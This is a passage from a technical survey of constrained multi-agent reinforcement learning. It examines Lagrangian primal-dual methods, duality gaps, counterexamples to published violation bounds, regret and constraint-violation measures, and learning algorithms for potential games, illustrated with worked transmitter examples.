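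Whether an equilibrium can be computed efficiently also depends on how the policy coordinates the players. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) consider players who learn without communication or shared randomness. Such learning produces a lottery over policies in which the players act independently. Assuming that PPAD problems take nearly exponential time, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find an accurate coarse correlated equilibrium that is a lottery over polynomially many such policies. This is consistent with the success of working backwards, which produces a policy that coordinates the players afresh in every state. The paper also gives a learning method whose error after T episodes of H steps is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). With ten steps per episode, reducing the error tenfold takes about 20 billion times as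 many episodes.

None of these results for Markov games includes limits on expected cost. Such a limit applies to the total cost over all steps and states, so how much cost the players may incur at the last step depends on how much they expect to incur everywhere else. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak observe that, for this reason, backward induction and the usual methods of dynamic programming can't be used in constrained games.

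## Proofs and counterexamples on pricing the constraints with Lagrange multipliers

Instead of limiting players' total cost, we can charge them a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost. Players then maximise reward minus λ times cost without constraints, so backward induction and ordinary learning algorithms for unconstrained games apply. With the right λ, a single decision-maker can earn the most reward possible within the original limit. With several players, this depends on whether they can correlate their actions, and some published guarantees are stronger than the method supports.

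### The primal-dual loop

The right price is usually unknown at the start, so a primal-dual algorithm searches for it:

1. Start with a price λ, usually 0.
2. Solve the unconstrained problem in which every unit of cost reduces the reward by λ.
3. Measure the expected cost C of the resulting policy and change the price to λ + η(C − b), or to 0 if that is negative. Here b is the limit and η is a small step size.
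4. Repeat from step 2.

A breached limit raises the price, and unused room lowers it. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the price.

Suppose the second transmitter always sends with probability 0.2, and the first must keep the collision probability at or below 0.1. The first earns 0.8p and causes collisions with probability 0.2p, so it may send half the time and succeed with probability 0.4. The priced objective is

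L(p, λ) = 0.8p + λ(0.1 − 0.2p).

L subtracts a penalty from the transmitter's reward for collisions above the limit and adds a bonus for staying below it. If a policy meets the limit, L is at least its reward, so for any multiplier λ ≥ 0 the maximum of L is at least the best constrained reward. The dual value is the lowest such maximum over all λ ≥ 0, and the duality gap is the dual value minus the best constrained reward. Here the maximum is 0.8 − 0.1λ for λ up to 4 and 0.1λ for higher λ. The dual value is therefore 0.4, at λ = 4, and the gap is zero.

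Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that constrained problems with a single decision-maker have no duality gap. If we plot each policy's expected cost and reward as a point, the points form a convex set, because both quantities are linear in the occupancy measure and the achievable occupancy measures form a convex set. The set's upper edge is therefore concave, so some straight line touches it at the cost limit and lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line is the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

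The loop can find the right multiplier without finding the right policy. The transmitter always sends when the multiplier is below 4, never sends when it is above 4, and is indifferent at 4. As the multiplier hovers around 4, the loop alternates between always sending and never sending. The average over rounds is correct, but half of the policies cause twice the permitted number of collisions.

### A two-by-two counterexample

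With several players, the method looks most promising in potential games. In these games, when one player alone changes strategy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly that player's gain. The transmitters play such a game, with sending probabilities as strategies, success rates as payoffs and p + q − pq as the potential. Alatur and colleagues proved that maximising the potential within a common limit gives a constrained Nash equilibrium. They also proved that subtracting the common cost, multiplied by the same Lagrange multiplier, from every player's payoff leaves an unconstrained potential game, for which practical algorithms exist.

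*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied the primal-dual loop to cooperative games, in which all players have the same objective. Alatur and colleagues describe its experimental results as good but unsupported by theory, and they give a game in which the loop has a duality gap.

Two players each choose action 1 or 2. Each earns 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if their choices differ. The cost is 1 if both choose 2 and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost may be at most 0.5.

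Let x and y be the probabilities with which the players independently choose action 2. The expected cost is xy and the expected reward is

3(1 − x)(1 − y) + 2x(1 − y) + 2(1 − x)y + 4xy = 3 − x − y + 3xy.

For a given cost c = xy, the reward is highest when x + y is lowest, which happens at x = y = √c. The best reward at cost c is therefore 3 − 2√c + 3c. Over the permitted range, that reward is highest at c = 0.5, where each player chooses action 2 with probability about 0.707 and the reward is about 3.09.

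With a multiplier λ on the constraint, the Lagrangian is 3 − x − y + 3xy + λ(0.5 − xy). It is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x, so for every λ some pair of deterministic actions maximises it. Both players choosing 1 gives 3 + 0.5λ, both choosing 2 gives 4 − 0.5λ, and a mismatch is worse than both choosing 1. The larger of the first two values is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 3.5. The dual value is therefore 3.5, and the duality gap is about 0.41.

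| Policy | Reward | Expected cost | Priced value at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Both choose 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Each independently chooses 2 with probability 0.707 | 3.09 | 0.5 | 3.09 |
| Both choose 1 or both choose 2, with equal probability | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

At the dual price, the independent players have two solutions. If both choose 1, they respect the limit and are in equilibrium, but earn less than they could. If both choose 2, their cost is twice the limit. Alatur and colleagues therefore call the method potentially unsafe as well as suboptimal. The best independent policy does not maximise the priced objective at any price.

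The last row of the table shows how correlation closes the gap. If both players choose their action from the same coin flip, their expected reward is 3.5 and their expected cost is 0.5, so they reach the dual value without breaking the limit. Neither gains by deviating, because mismatched actions give a reward of only 2. In the plot of cost against reward, correlated policies can reach the whole line from (0, 3) to (1, 4), while independent policies can reach only the curve 3 − 2√c + 3c, which lies below it.

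Alatur and colleagues give the same explanation in terms of decision processes. Treating a cooperative game as a single-agent problem over joint actions gives a problem with no duality gap, but its solution may not split into one independent policy per player.

Some games have no duality gap even when players act independently. For the transmitters with a common collision limit of 0.1, the potential is at most 1, and it reaches 1 within the limit when one always sends and the other stays silent. A multiplier of 0 gives the same value. But the potential is also 1 when both always send, so the game with this multiplier also has a solution that breaks the limit.

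### Duality for one player at a time

Chen and colleagues proved a duality theorem that is consistent with the counterexample. In their theorem, the joint policy is fixed and one player can modify its instructions. Under a version of the strong Slater condition for such modifications, the value of the best feasible modification equals the dual value of that player's own problem. The proof represents policies as probability distributions over complete histories of play. Reward and cost are linear in these distributions, and the distributions that one player can produce by randomised modifications form a compact convex set.

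In the two-by-two game, suppose player 2 chooses action 2 with probability 0.707. Player 1's reward then rises by 1.12 per unit of x and its expected cost by 0.707, so a multiplier of about 1.59 makes player 1 indifferent. At that multiplier, player 1's dual value is 3.09, which equals its best constrained reward. By symmetry, the same holds for player 2. The best independent policy is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the priced game with multiplier 1.59, although it doesn't maximise that game's potential.

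Lagrange multipliers can thus support a constrained Nash equilibrium even when the joint problem has a duality gap. An algorithm would have to find both the right multiplier and the right equilibrium of the resulting game. At a multiplier of 1.59, both players choosing 1 and both choosing 2 are also equilibria, but the loop would leave the multiplier unchanged only at the mixed equilibrium.

Players may also need different multipliers for the same constraint. Under the common collision limit, the transmitters have an equilibrium at (0.5, 0.2). There, an extra unit of sending gives the first transmitter 0.8 successes and 0.2 collisions, so its multiplier is 4. The second gets 0.5 of each, so its multiplier is 1. A shared multiplier cannot support this equilibrium. Along the curve of equilibria, it supports only the even split, with a value of about 2.16, and the two extremes where one transmitter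 always sends, with a value of 0. Using the same multiplier for all players therefore selects among equilibria as well as enforcing the limit.

*Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) uses one Lagrange multiplier common to all players and treats it as the action of an extra player, who gains when the others exceed the limit. The shared constraints are linear in the players' actions, and the games are strongly monotone, a condition on how the players' marginal payoffs change that generalises strict concavity to several players. Together these conditions ensure that exactly one equilibrium has a common multiplier. Neither the transmitters' game nor the two-by-two game is monotone, because each player's marginal payoff depends only on the other's action.

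### An algorithm for correlated equilibria

An earlier paper, *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), fixes the prices and looks for a correlated equilibrium of the resulting unconstrained game. Chen and colleagues object that such an equilibrium need not satisfy the original constraints. In the two-by-two game at a price of 1, both players choosing 2 is such an equilibrium.

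Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the Lagrange multipliers as well. In each round, their algorithm holds the multipliers fixed and finds an approximate correlated equilibrium of the resulting game, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. It then updates every player's multipliers, which stay within a range that depends on the slack in the players' constraints. After T rounds with step size 1/√T, it returns the policy from a round chosen at random.

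They state that the expected gain from deviating and the expected constraint violation are both of order 1/√T + ε. They solve each priced game with V-learning, in which players separately update their estimates of how valuable each state is. One round takes about H⁵SA²/ε² samples, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the largest number of actions any one player has. With about H⁴/ε² rounds, the total is of order H⁹SA²/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many samples, and doubling H takes 512 times as many. The bound doesn't include the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

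The bound on the gain holds, but the bound on the violation is wrong. In the two-by-two game, suppose the equilibrium solver returns "both choose 2" when the price is below 1 and "both choose 1" when it is above 1, which are exact equilibria. If the algorithm runs for a million rounds, the price reaches 1 after about 2,000 rounds and then alternates around it, so about half of the policies that the algorithm might return have an expected cost of 1. Chen and colleagues measure violation as the excess over the limit divided by the available slack, which is 0.5 here. Their theorem bounds the expected violation below 0.009, but in this game it is about 0.5.

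Late in the proof, an error arises when the proof sums an inequality over all rounds that holds only for a fixed comparison price, then substitutes a price that is positive only in rounds that break the limit. The substitution is meant to stop rounds under the limit from offsetting those over it, but the summed inequality requires the same price in every round. The small average gain doesn't reveal the problem. When both players choose 2, the best feasible deviation lowers a player's reward from 4 to 3, so the gap is −1.

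A weaker bound still holds. Each violation raises the multiplier, so if the multiplier stays bounded, the violations can't add up to much more than the unused room in other rounds. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) proves that the multiplier stays bounded in games where some policy meets every limit with slack. The bound depends on the rewards, the slack and the step size, but not on the number of rounds T. With steps of order 1/√T, the average violation is then of order 1/√T. The proof assumes that updates use expected costs, but the paper's implemented algorithm uses observed costs, and the theorem doesn't account for their noise.

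Chen and colleagues' algorithm can therefore satisfy the constraints on average over the policies it might return. Players could treat the random choice of round as part of their policy and keep it hidden from one another. In the two-by-two game, this gives almost exactly the even mixture in the table, which is a constrained correlated equilibrium. In general, the mixture need not be such an equilibrium, because averaging limits across rounds also lets players deviate in new ways. Chen and colleagues claim that their equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time, but this doesn't follow from their algorithm, and it would be hard to reconcile with the hardness result for playerwise limits.

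### Changing the policy over time

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) has the players carry out the whole sequence of rounds instead of picking one. It divides an endless game into epochs of T₀ steps. At the start of each epoch, an oracle (a solver the paper leaves unspecified) returns a stationary Nash equilibrium of the game under the current multipliers. The players use it for that epoch, observe their costs, and update the multipliers for the next. All players share the same constraints and multipliers.

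The oracle must do most of the computation. The problem it solves is PPAD-complete in general, and Das and colleagues do not analyze running time. They suggest that some classes of games, including potential games and two-player zero-sum games, allow more efficient solvers.

They also assume the strong Slater condition and bounded rewards and costs, and that the average over one epoch is an unbiased estimate of the long-run average from any starting state. In a game with several states, the last assumption usually holds only approximately, because the first few steps depend on the epoch's starting state. They assume T₀ is large enough to make up for this.

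Under these conditions, they prove that the long-run average of every cost meets its limit with probability 1. This result applies to the costs the players actually incur, so it is stronger in one respect than a limit on an expected value. But it doesn't guarantee that the limits are met in any particular epoch. In the two-by-two game, the players may spend one epoch choosing 2, at twice the permitted cost, and the next choosing 1, so the average cost tends to 0.5 only as play continues.

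The same alternation earns 3.5 on average, although independent players who always use the same policy can't earn more than 3.09. The players randomise independently within each epoch but switch actions at the same time, so the clock coordinates them in place of the shared coin. The theorem of Das and colleagues therefore doesn't contradict the duality gap for stationary policies. They explicitly don't claim that the sequence converges to a stationary policy that is feasible and approximately an equilibrium.

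They do claim that the sequence as a whole is an approximate Nash equilibrium. No player should be able to gain more than ηB²/2 per step on average, even by a deviation that varies over time, as long as the long-run average costs stay within their limits. B bounds how far any single step's cost can be from its limit. A smaller η should therefore give a more accurate equilibrium.

This can fail if the price keeps swinging. In the two-by-two game, both players choosing 1 is a Nash equilibrium at every price, and both choosing 2 is a Nash equilibrium at every price up to 2. The oracle may return any equilibrium, so it may have both players choose 2 until the price passes 2, then have both choose 1 until the price returns to 0, and keep repeating this cycle.

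Now suppose player 1 has two side jobs that it can do at any step, one paying 0.15 and the other 0.05. Each adds 0.1 to the common cost. At the equilibria of the priced games, player 1 does the better-paid job only when the price is below 1.5, and the other only when it is below 0.5. It would do better to skip the worse-paid job when the price is below 0.5 and do the better-paid one when the price is above 1.5. Each swap leaves the total cost unchanged and earns player 1 an extra 0.1. The price is above 1.5 about 23% of the time and below 0.5 slightly more often, so player 1 can gain about 0.023 per step.

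Making η smaller slows the swings but doesn't shrink them, so the gain remains. With η = 0.01, the theorem permits a gain of less than 0.003. The claim therefore needs another condition, for example that the prices converge. At a constant price, moving a cost from one epoch to another can't help, since every epoch's policy is already a best response at that price.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) also uses a policy that responds to a changing multiplier. It considers agents with separable dynamics, who agree on the multiplier by communicating over a network. The paper's bound on the constraint violation shrinks with more rounds of communication, a better-connected network, smaller multiplier steps and a more expressive class of policies. Its convergence result requires the multiplier to approach its optimal value, which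 standard diminishing step sizes ensure. The experiments use a fixed step size, so the multiplier may stay a bounded distance from that value.

### The claim of strong duality for potential games

Feng and colleagues knew of the two-by-two counterexample and proposed an extra assumption to rescue the primal-dual method. They state that a Markov potential game with a shared constraint has no duality gap if it satisfies the strong Slater condition. Their test for this condition is to solve, for each player, a two-player zero-sum game in which that player tries to minimise the expected cost and the others, acting as one opponent, try to maximise it. The condition holds if every player can keep the cost strictly below the limit.

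The counterexample passes this test. Either player can choose action 1, which brings the cost to 0 whatever the other does and leaves a slack of 0.5. The constraint is shared, and the game is a potential game because the players have the same reward. Feng and colleagues use discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, but with one state and stationary policies, discounting only multiplies the rewards, the costs and the limit by the same factor.

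Both papers also consider only product policies, so the counterexample shows that the strong-duality theorem is false as stated.

Feng and colleagues sketch a proof that follows the one by Chen and colleagues but lets all the players' policies vary at once. They assert that the distributions over histories produced by these policies form a convex set. As with occupancy measures, that holds for correlated policies but not for independent ones, because the even mixture of "both choose 1" and "both choose 2" isn't a product policy.

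The sketch also treats the potential as linear in these distributions. The derivation changes one player's policy at a time, but each change involves a different player's reward, so this step is valid only when the rewards coincide or the potential has additional structure. In a cooperative game, allowing correlated policies would repair the theorem, but the resulting solution might not be a Nash equilibrium.

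The analysis of their algorithm doesn't need the false theorem. It uses duality only for the problem of optimising one player's policy while the other players' policies are fixed, and the strong Slater condition rules out a duality gap for that problem. The algorithm is similar to that of Chen and colleagues, except that the oracle returns an approximate Nash equilibrium of the priced potential game. Feng and colleagues give a total of order 1/ε⁵ samples, from about 1/ε² rounds of about 1/ε³ samples each.

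But the proof also sets a separate comparison multiplier for each round after summing over rounds, so its bound on the violation fails for the same reason. In the two-by-two game with a million rounds and an exact oracle, the theorem bounds the expected excess over the limit by about 0.016, but the algorithm can return policies with an expected excess of 0.25. The variant that Feng and colleagues propose, which gives later rounds more weight, doesn't help because the alternation continues to the end.

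Lagrange multipliers are better justified in some narrower settings, such as the two-player zero-sum games with independent state transitions in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). For potential games with a shared constraint, Alatur and colleagues don't use multipliers. Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint and lets one player at a time improve its own policy without violating the constraint.

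## Bounds on regret and constraint violation when players learn by playing

Players who don't know the game have to try actions to learn their rewards and costs, and they may break their limits while doing so. Theorems about such learning bound the reward players miss and how far they exceed their limits over T rounds. A bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round goes to zero. For example, a bound of 5√T permits an average of 0.5 per round after 100 rounds but only 0.005 after a million.

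### Net violation and total excess

If a player's cost in round t is Cₜ and its limit is b, there are two common ways to measure violation:

- net violation: max(0, Σₜ (Cₜ − b))
- total excess: Σₜ max(0, Cₜ − b)

Suppose a transmitter with a 40% limit alternates between sending rates of 80% and 0%. Its net violation is zero, but it exceeds the limit by 0.4 in half the rounds, so its total excess after 100 rounds is 20.

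Net violation suits limits on something that accumulates, such as energy drawn from a battery, while total excess suits harms that a later round can't undo. Maddux and Kamgarpour give the example of heating a building, where occupants will tolerate an occasional uncomfortable temperature but the controller should avoid it. They call limits on net violation "soft constraints".

Total excess is never smaller than net violation, so a bound on total excess also bounds net violation. It also bounds the number of rounds that exceed the limit by a given amount or more. For example, if the total excess is at most 5√T, then at most 50,000 of a million rounds (5%) can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more.

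The violation bounds of Chen and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues fail because their arguments control only the net sum of violations. The long-run guarantee of Das and colleagues also covers only the net sum.

### From low regret to a coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose all players have low regret and low total excess after T rounds. A mediator now picks one of those rounds at random and tells each player to repeat the action it took then. If player i always obeys, its expected reward is its average reward over the T rounds,

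(1/T) Σₜ rᵢ(aₜ).

If it ignores the mediator and always plays some permitted action a′, its expected reward is

(1/T) Σₜ rᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ,ₜ),

where a₋ᵢ,ₜ is what the others did in round t. Regret is the largest possible difference between the two sums, so player i can't gain more than its regret divided by T. By the same reasoning, obeying exceeds its limit by an average of its total excess divided by T. The record of play is therefore an approximate constrained coarse correlated equilibrium, and its error is the largest of these averages over all players. Maddux and Kamgarpour prove this for games in which players also observe a context, such as the weather, before each round. The alternatives are then rules that assign an action to each context.

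The argument requires that a player's permitted actions don't depend on what the others do. Otherwise, it matters which alternative actions regret is measured against. Meng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Online Game with Time-Varying Coupled Inequality Constraints*, study players who share a limit that changes from round to round. In their algorithm, each player adjusts its action and a Lagrange multiplier, and exchanges multipliers with its neighbours in a network. Regret and net violation both grow sublinearly, but regret is measured only against fixed actions that would have met the limit in every round.

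Suppose that two transmitters' sending rates may add up to at most 0.6, and the second alternates between 0.1 and 0.5. The highest fixed rate at which the first could have sent without breaking the limit in any round is 0.1, but a rate of 0.3 would have met the limit on average. These rates would have given it average success rates of 0.07 and 0.21. A transmitter with no regret in the sense of Meng and colleagues might therefore still gain 0.14 per round by deviating while keeping its expected cost within the limit.

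Low regret doesn't lead to a Nash equilibrium in general, because players who learn together can end up with correlated actions. In the two-by-two game from the previous section, both players earn 3 if they both choose 1, 4 if they both choose 2, and 2 if they differ. If they alternate between both choosing 1 and both choosing 2, each averages 3.5. Always choosing 1 would have earned a player 2.5 on average, and always choosing 2 would have earned 3, so neither has any regret. But if each player instead chooses 2 half the time independently, each earns only 2.75 on average and could raise this to 3 by always choosing 2. That deviation satisfies the constraint, since its expected cost of 0.5 equals the limit, so the independent strategies aren't a constrained Nash equilibrium.

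Computational hardness also suggests that low regret does not always lead to a Nash equilibrium. Efficient algorithms achieve low regret in every finite one-shot game, so if low regret always produced a Nash equilibrium, they would efficiently solve a PPAD-hard problem. Learning can still lead to an equilibrium in games with more structure. For example, Meng and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a constrained Nash equilibrium if the changing game converges to a strongly monotone one.

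### Learning which actions are permitted

In Maddux and Kamgarpour's setting, players know neither their rewards nor their constraints. They assume that similar actions have similar effects, so they can estimate the cost of an action they have never tried. The estimate comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each action a predicted cost μ and an uncertainty σ. With a suitable multiplier β, the true cost lies between μ − βσ and μ + βσ with high probability.

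A player rules out an action only if the lower end of this range is over the limit. A transmitter that doesn't know how fast sending drains its battery may therefore try a rate of 0.8 until its readings show that this uses too much energy. The player favours the remaining actions with high estimated rewards, using an existing method for "sleeping experts", a prediction problem in which some options are unavailable in some rounds.

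As long as the ranges are correct, this rule never excludes a truly permitted action, so the player can compete with the best permitted action. If the rule wrongly allows an action, the lower end of that action's range is still within the limit, so its true cost exceeds the limit by at most the width of the range, 2βσ, and σ shrinks as readings accumulate.

With K actions and |Z| possible contexts, the regret after T rounds is of order √(|Z|T log K) + γ₀√T, and the total violation of constraint m is of order γₘ√T. Here γ₀ and γₘ measure how much information T noisy observations can give about the reward and the constraint. The average regret and violation per round go to zero only if γ₀ and γₘ grow more slowly than √T, which depends on how smooth the reward and constraint functions are. The regret bound matches the best earlier bound for unconstrained games of this kind, up to logarithmic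 factors. If the contexts form a continuum of dimension d, the first term in the regret becomes T^((d+1)/(d+2)), or T^(3/4) for d = 2.

The method can break limits in early rounds because it uses optimistic estimates for untested actions. Methods that tolerate no violations must start from a known permitted action, and Maddux and Kamgarpour note that the existing ones cover only a single player. They leave constraints that depend on several players' actions to future work.

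### Zero-sum games with independent transitions

*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Dongsheng Ding and colleagues, covers sequential games with a constraint that both players share. One player tries to minimise a reward and the other to maximise it, over T episodes of L steps each. Each player has its own state, which only its own actions affect, and neither knows its transition probabilities at first.

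If q₁ and q₂ are the players' occupancy measures, the expected reward in episode t is

Σ q₁(x, a) q₂(y, b) rₜ(x, y, a, b),

summed over both players' states x and y and actions a and b. Because the transitions are independent, the joint occupancy is a product, and the reward is linear in each player's own measure. The constraint is a limit on the sum of the two players' expected costs, Σ q₁g + Σ q₂h, so it is linear too. It could represent a shared budget, but not a limit on collisions, which depend on the product of the players' sending rates.

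Rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, but costs may vary only randomly around fixed averages, because a 2009 theorem by Mannor and colleagues shows that no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation when the constraints change arbitrarily. Meng and colleagues obtain both for changing constraints without contradicting the theorem, because they compare the learner only with alternatives that meet the limit in every round, while Mannor and colleagues use alternatives that need to meet it only on average.

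The algorithm of Ding and colleagues repeats these steps:

1. Each player estimates its transition probabilities from past visits and forms a set of plausible transition models around them.
2. It considers every occupancy measure that some plausible model allows. This optimism encourages exploration, since a player can aim for states that it might be able to reach.
3. It shifts its occupancy measure towards actions that did well in the last episode, after charging for their costs at the current price λ. This step is called mirror descent, and it includes a penalty for moving far from the previous measure.
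4. The players change λ to max(0, λ + C − b), where C is their combined cost and b is the limit.

With five possible next states, 50 state-action pairs, 100,000 episodes and 99% confidence, the plausible models lie within a distance of about 1 from the estimate after 200 visits and about 0.1 after 20,000. (The largest possible distance is 2.)

With a single state, step 3 multiplies the minimising player's probability of each action by exp(−η(V × reward + λ × cost)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Ding and colleagues set η = 1/(TL) and V = L√T, so a reward difference of 1 between two actions changes their relative odds by a factor of e^(1/√T) per episode. For T = 10,000 episodes, that is a change of about 1% per episode.

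As in other primal-dual methods, step 4 controls only net violation. The sum of C − b over all episodes can't exceed the final value of λ. If λ stays of order √T, the net violation does too, apart from errors in the estimated transitions.

With high probability, both regret and net violation are at most of order

(|X| + |Y|) L √(T(|A| + |B|)),

up to logarithmic factors, where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of states and |A| and |B| the numbers of actions of the two players. The bound involves the sum of the numbers of states, not their product, because the players' states move independently. Its dependence on T is the best possible. The only condition on the constraint is that some joint policy satisfies it with room to spare, which is much weaker than the strong Slater condition.

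With ten states, two actions per player and five steps per episode, the expression is 200√T. Even if the omitted factors were 1, the bound would guarantee an average violation below 0.1 per episode only after four million episodes.

Ding and colleagues also define regret in an unusual way. They compute a constrained Nash equilibrium of the whole sequence of games in hindsight, then evaluate each player's policies against the opponent's equilibrium policy. They don't compare those policies with the best response to the opponent's actual play, because sublinear bounds on that kind of regret are hard to achieve.

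The difference matters in a matching game where both players choose heads or tails, and the maximising player earns 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium, both toss fair coins. Either choice gives an average reward of ½ against a fair coin, so the regret that Ding and colleagues use is zero whatever the players do. If both choose heads in every episode, this regret is still zero, although the minimising player could cut the other's reward from 1 to 0 by switching to tails. Low regret of this kind therefore doesn't establish that the players have learned an equilibrium, even though Ding and colleagues present the theorem as a result about learning one.

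### Potential games, one player at a time

For potential games with a common limit, Alatur and colleagues have the players improve a feasible policy one player at a time. In every round, each player solves its own constrained Markov decision process to find a nearly best response while the others hold their policies fixed. The player with the largest improvement adopts its new policy, and the process stops when no player can improve by more than ε/2.

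The process must stop because each change raises the potential by more than ε/2, and the potential can rise by at most nH above its starting value, where n is the number of players and H is the number of steps. When the players know the game, they therefore make at most 2nH/ε changes. With two players, ten steps and ε = 0.5, the limit is 80 changes.

Suppose the two transmitters under the common collision limit of 0.1 both start at a sending rate of 0.2. The first can raise its rate to 0.5, which increases its success rate from 0.16 to 0.4. The second could have gained as much by moving first, but now the collision probability is at the limit and it can't raise its rate. The process ends at (0.5, 0.2), where the first transmitter succeeds four times as often as the second. If both start silent, the first to move takes the whole channel.

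The best responses must respect the limit exactly. Suppose small errors move the transmitters to (0.35, 0.35), where the collision probability is 0.1225. Either transmitter could get back within the limit by cutting its rate to about 0.286, but that would lower its success rate. The algorithm accepts only changes that raise a player's reward, so it would stop at a policy that breaks the limit. Alatur and colleagues cite this risk as the reason for requiring every intermediate policy to be feasible.

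Finding a feasible policy to start from can be hard. With a single common constraint it is easy, because the players can minimise the constraint's cost as if they were one decision-maker. This problem always has a deterministic solution, and each player can carry out their part of it separately.

When the players don't know the transition probabilities, the number of samples they need depends on how they can explore. With a simulator, they can sample the outcome of any action in any state. Each player uses these outcomes to estimate a model, solves it with a primal-dual method, and combines the resulting policies into one whose reward and cost equal their averages. The policies can be combined this way because only one player is changing its policy, so its possible occupancy measures form a convex set.

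The total number of samples is then of order

n|S|H⁸ Σ|Aᵢ| / (ε³ζ²),

plus a smaller term of order n²H⁴/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. |S| is the number of states, |Aᵢ| the number of player i's actions, and ζ the slack in the strong Slater condition, meaning the amount by which any player can always get below the limit.

Without a simulator, the players can learn only by acting in the game, and they must keep to the limit while they do so. Alatur and colleagues therefore assume that each player always has access to a policy that stays below the limit by at least c, whatever feasible policies the others use. A transmitter, for instance, can stay silent. The bound becomes

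n|S|²H¹⁰ Σ|Aᵢ| / (ε⁵c²),

plus the same smaller term. Every policy that the players try then keeps its expected cost within the limit, with high probability.

For two players with two actions each, three states, ten steps, ε = 0.5 and a slack of 1, the first expression is about 19 billion samples and the second about 23 trillion. These are upper bounds with constants left out, and the algorithm may need far fewer samples. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 8 with a simulator and by 32 without one. Both bounds cover only a single constraint because the single-player methods they use have the same limit.

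### Games that nearly have a potential

Few sequential games have an exact potential, and it can be hard to check whether a particular game does. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows an error of up to α. A function is an α-potential if, whenever one player changes its policy, the change in the function is within α of the change in that player's payoff. Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has such a function for some α. In congestion games, where players share resources such as roads, the paper's upper bound on α falls as the number of players grows. If players have nearly the same objective, the bound is proportional to the differences between their objectives.

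In *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential* (2024), Das and Eksin add common constraints and prove that an ε-approximate constrained Nash equilibrium exists for every ε above α if at least one policy is feasible and the α-potential is continuous. The feasible policy with the highest α-potential is such an equilibrium. If a player could gain more than ε by a feasible change of policy, the α-potential would rise by more than ε − α, which is impossible at its maximum. This argument doesn't need the strong Slater condition.

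Their learning algorithm does need it. The algorithm resembles that of Alatur and colleagues but allows several constraints and discounted rewards over an infinite horizon. The players must know α and be able to solve each single-player problem efficiently. Every policy they adopt is feasible, and they reach an ε-approximate equilibrium with high probability for any ε above 4α if they simulate enough steps to estimate their rewards.

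The factor of 4 comes from errors in estimating a player's gain. A player changes its policy only if its estimated gain exceeds ε/2. Each of the two values it compares may be off by as much as ε/8, so its true gain may be as low as ε/4. The α-potential then rises by at least ε/4 − α, which is positive only if ε is greater than 4α.

With rewards between −1 and 1, the algorithm stops after at most 4nα′/(ε − 4α) changes, where α′ = α + 2/(1 − γ). For two players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.4, this bound is 400 changes if α is 0, about 800 if α is 0.05 and about 4,000 if α is 0.09. The number of samples is polynomial, but the exact polynomial depends on the single-player method.

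Although every finite game has an α-potential, the guarantee is useful only when α is small. It tells us nothing about the transmitter and jammer from the section on existence when they play without any limits. Suppose the transmitter starts sending, then the jammer starts, then the transmitter stops, then the jammer stops. The players making these changes gain 1, ½, 0 and ½, a total of 2. Any function of their policies returns to its original value after the four changes, so for at least one of them, the change in the function must differ from the player's gain by at least ½. Hence α is at least ½, and the algorithm's guarantee applies only for ε above 2. But neither player can gain more than 1 by changing its policy, so every policy satisfies the guarantee.

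### Learning without taking turns

The algorithms of Alatur and colleagues and of Das and Eksin require players to keep their policies fixed while another learns, and to compare their improvements. Jordan and colleagues avoid the need for this coordination in potential games with a common cost. All players update at the same time, using only the state and their own actions, rewards and costs.

Their method replaces the original problem with a series of easier ones. If πₜ is the current joint policy and Φ the potential, the next policy should maximise

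Φ(π) − ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η)

subject to

C(π) + ‖π − πₜ‖²/(2η) + β ≤ b.

The squared distance penalizes large moves and counts toward the limit. If η is small enough, it also removes the false optima that make the original problem hard. The constant β keeps the next policy slightly below the limit.

No player knows Φ, but in a potential game each player can follow the gradient of its own reward instead, so the players can solve this problem together without communicating. When the estimated cost is too high, all players switch to the gradient that lowers the cost. They switch at the same time because they all observe the same cost, so the method doesn't extend directly to players with different costs. If the players have the same cost function but different limits, they can share their limits and use the lowest.

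If both transmitters start at 0.2 and use exact gradients, their rates stay equal and approach 0.316, or slightly less because of β. When they took turns from the same starting point, they reached (0.5, 0.2). Simultaneous learning gives a fairer result here, but the combined success rate is about 0.43 instead of 0.5.

With exact gradients, the method solves on the order of 1/ε² outer problems with 1/ε² steps each, for a total on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps. When players estimate the gradients from play, they need more steps and a batch of samples at each step, for a total on the order of 1/ε⁷ samples. Halving ε then takes 128 times as many samples.

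The theorem assumes that the players' cost starts strictly below the limit. It also assumes that from any policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, the players can move to a nearby policy whose cost, plus a penalty for the distance moved, is below the limit by a fixed margin. This rules out policies whose cost is just under the limit and cannot be lowered by a small change. The collision limit satisfies this condition because near the limit, both transmitters can reduce collisions by sending slightly less. Finally, every state that the players might later visit must be a possible initial state.

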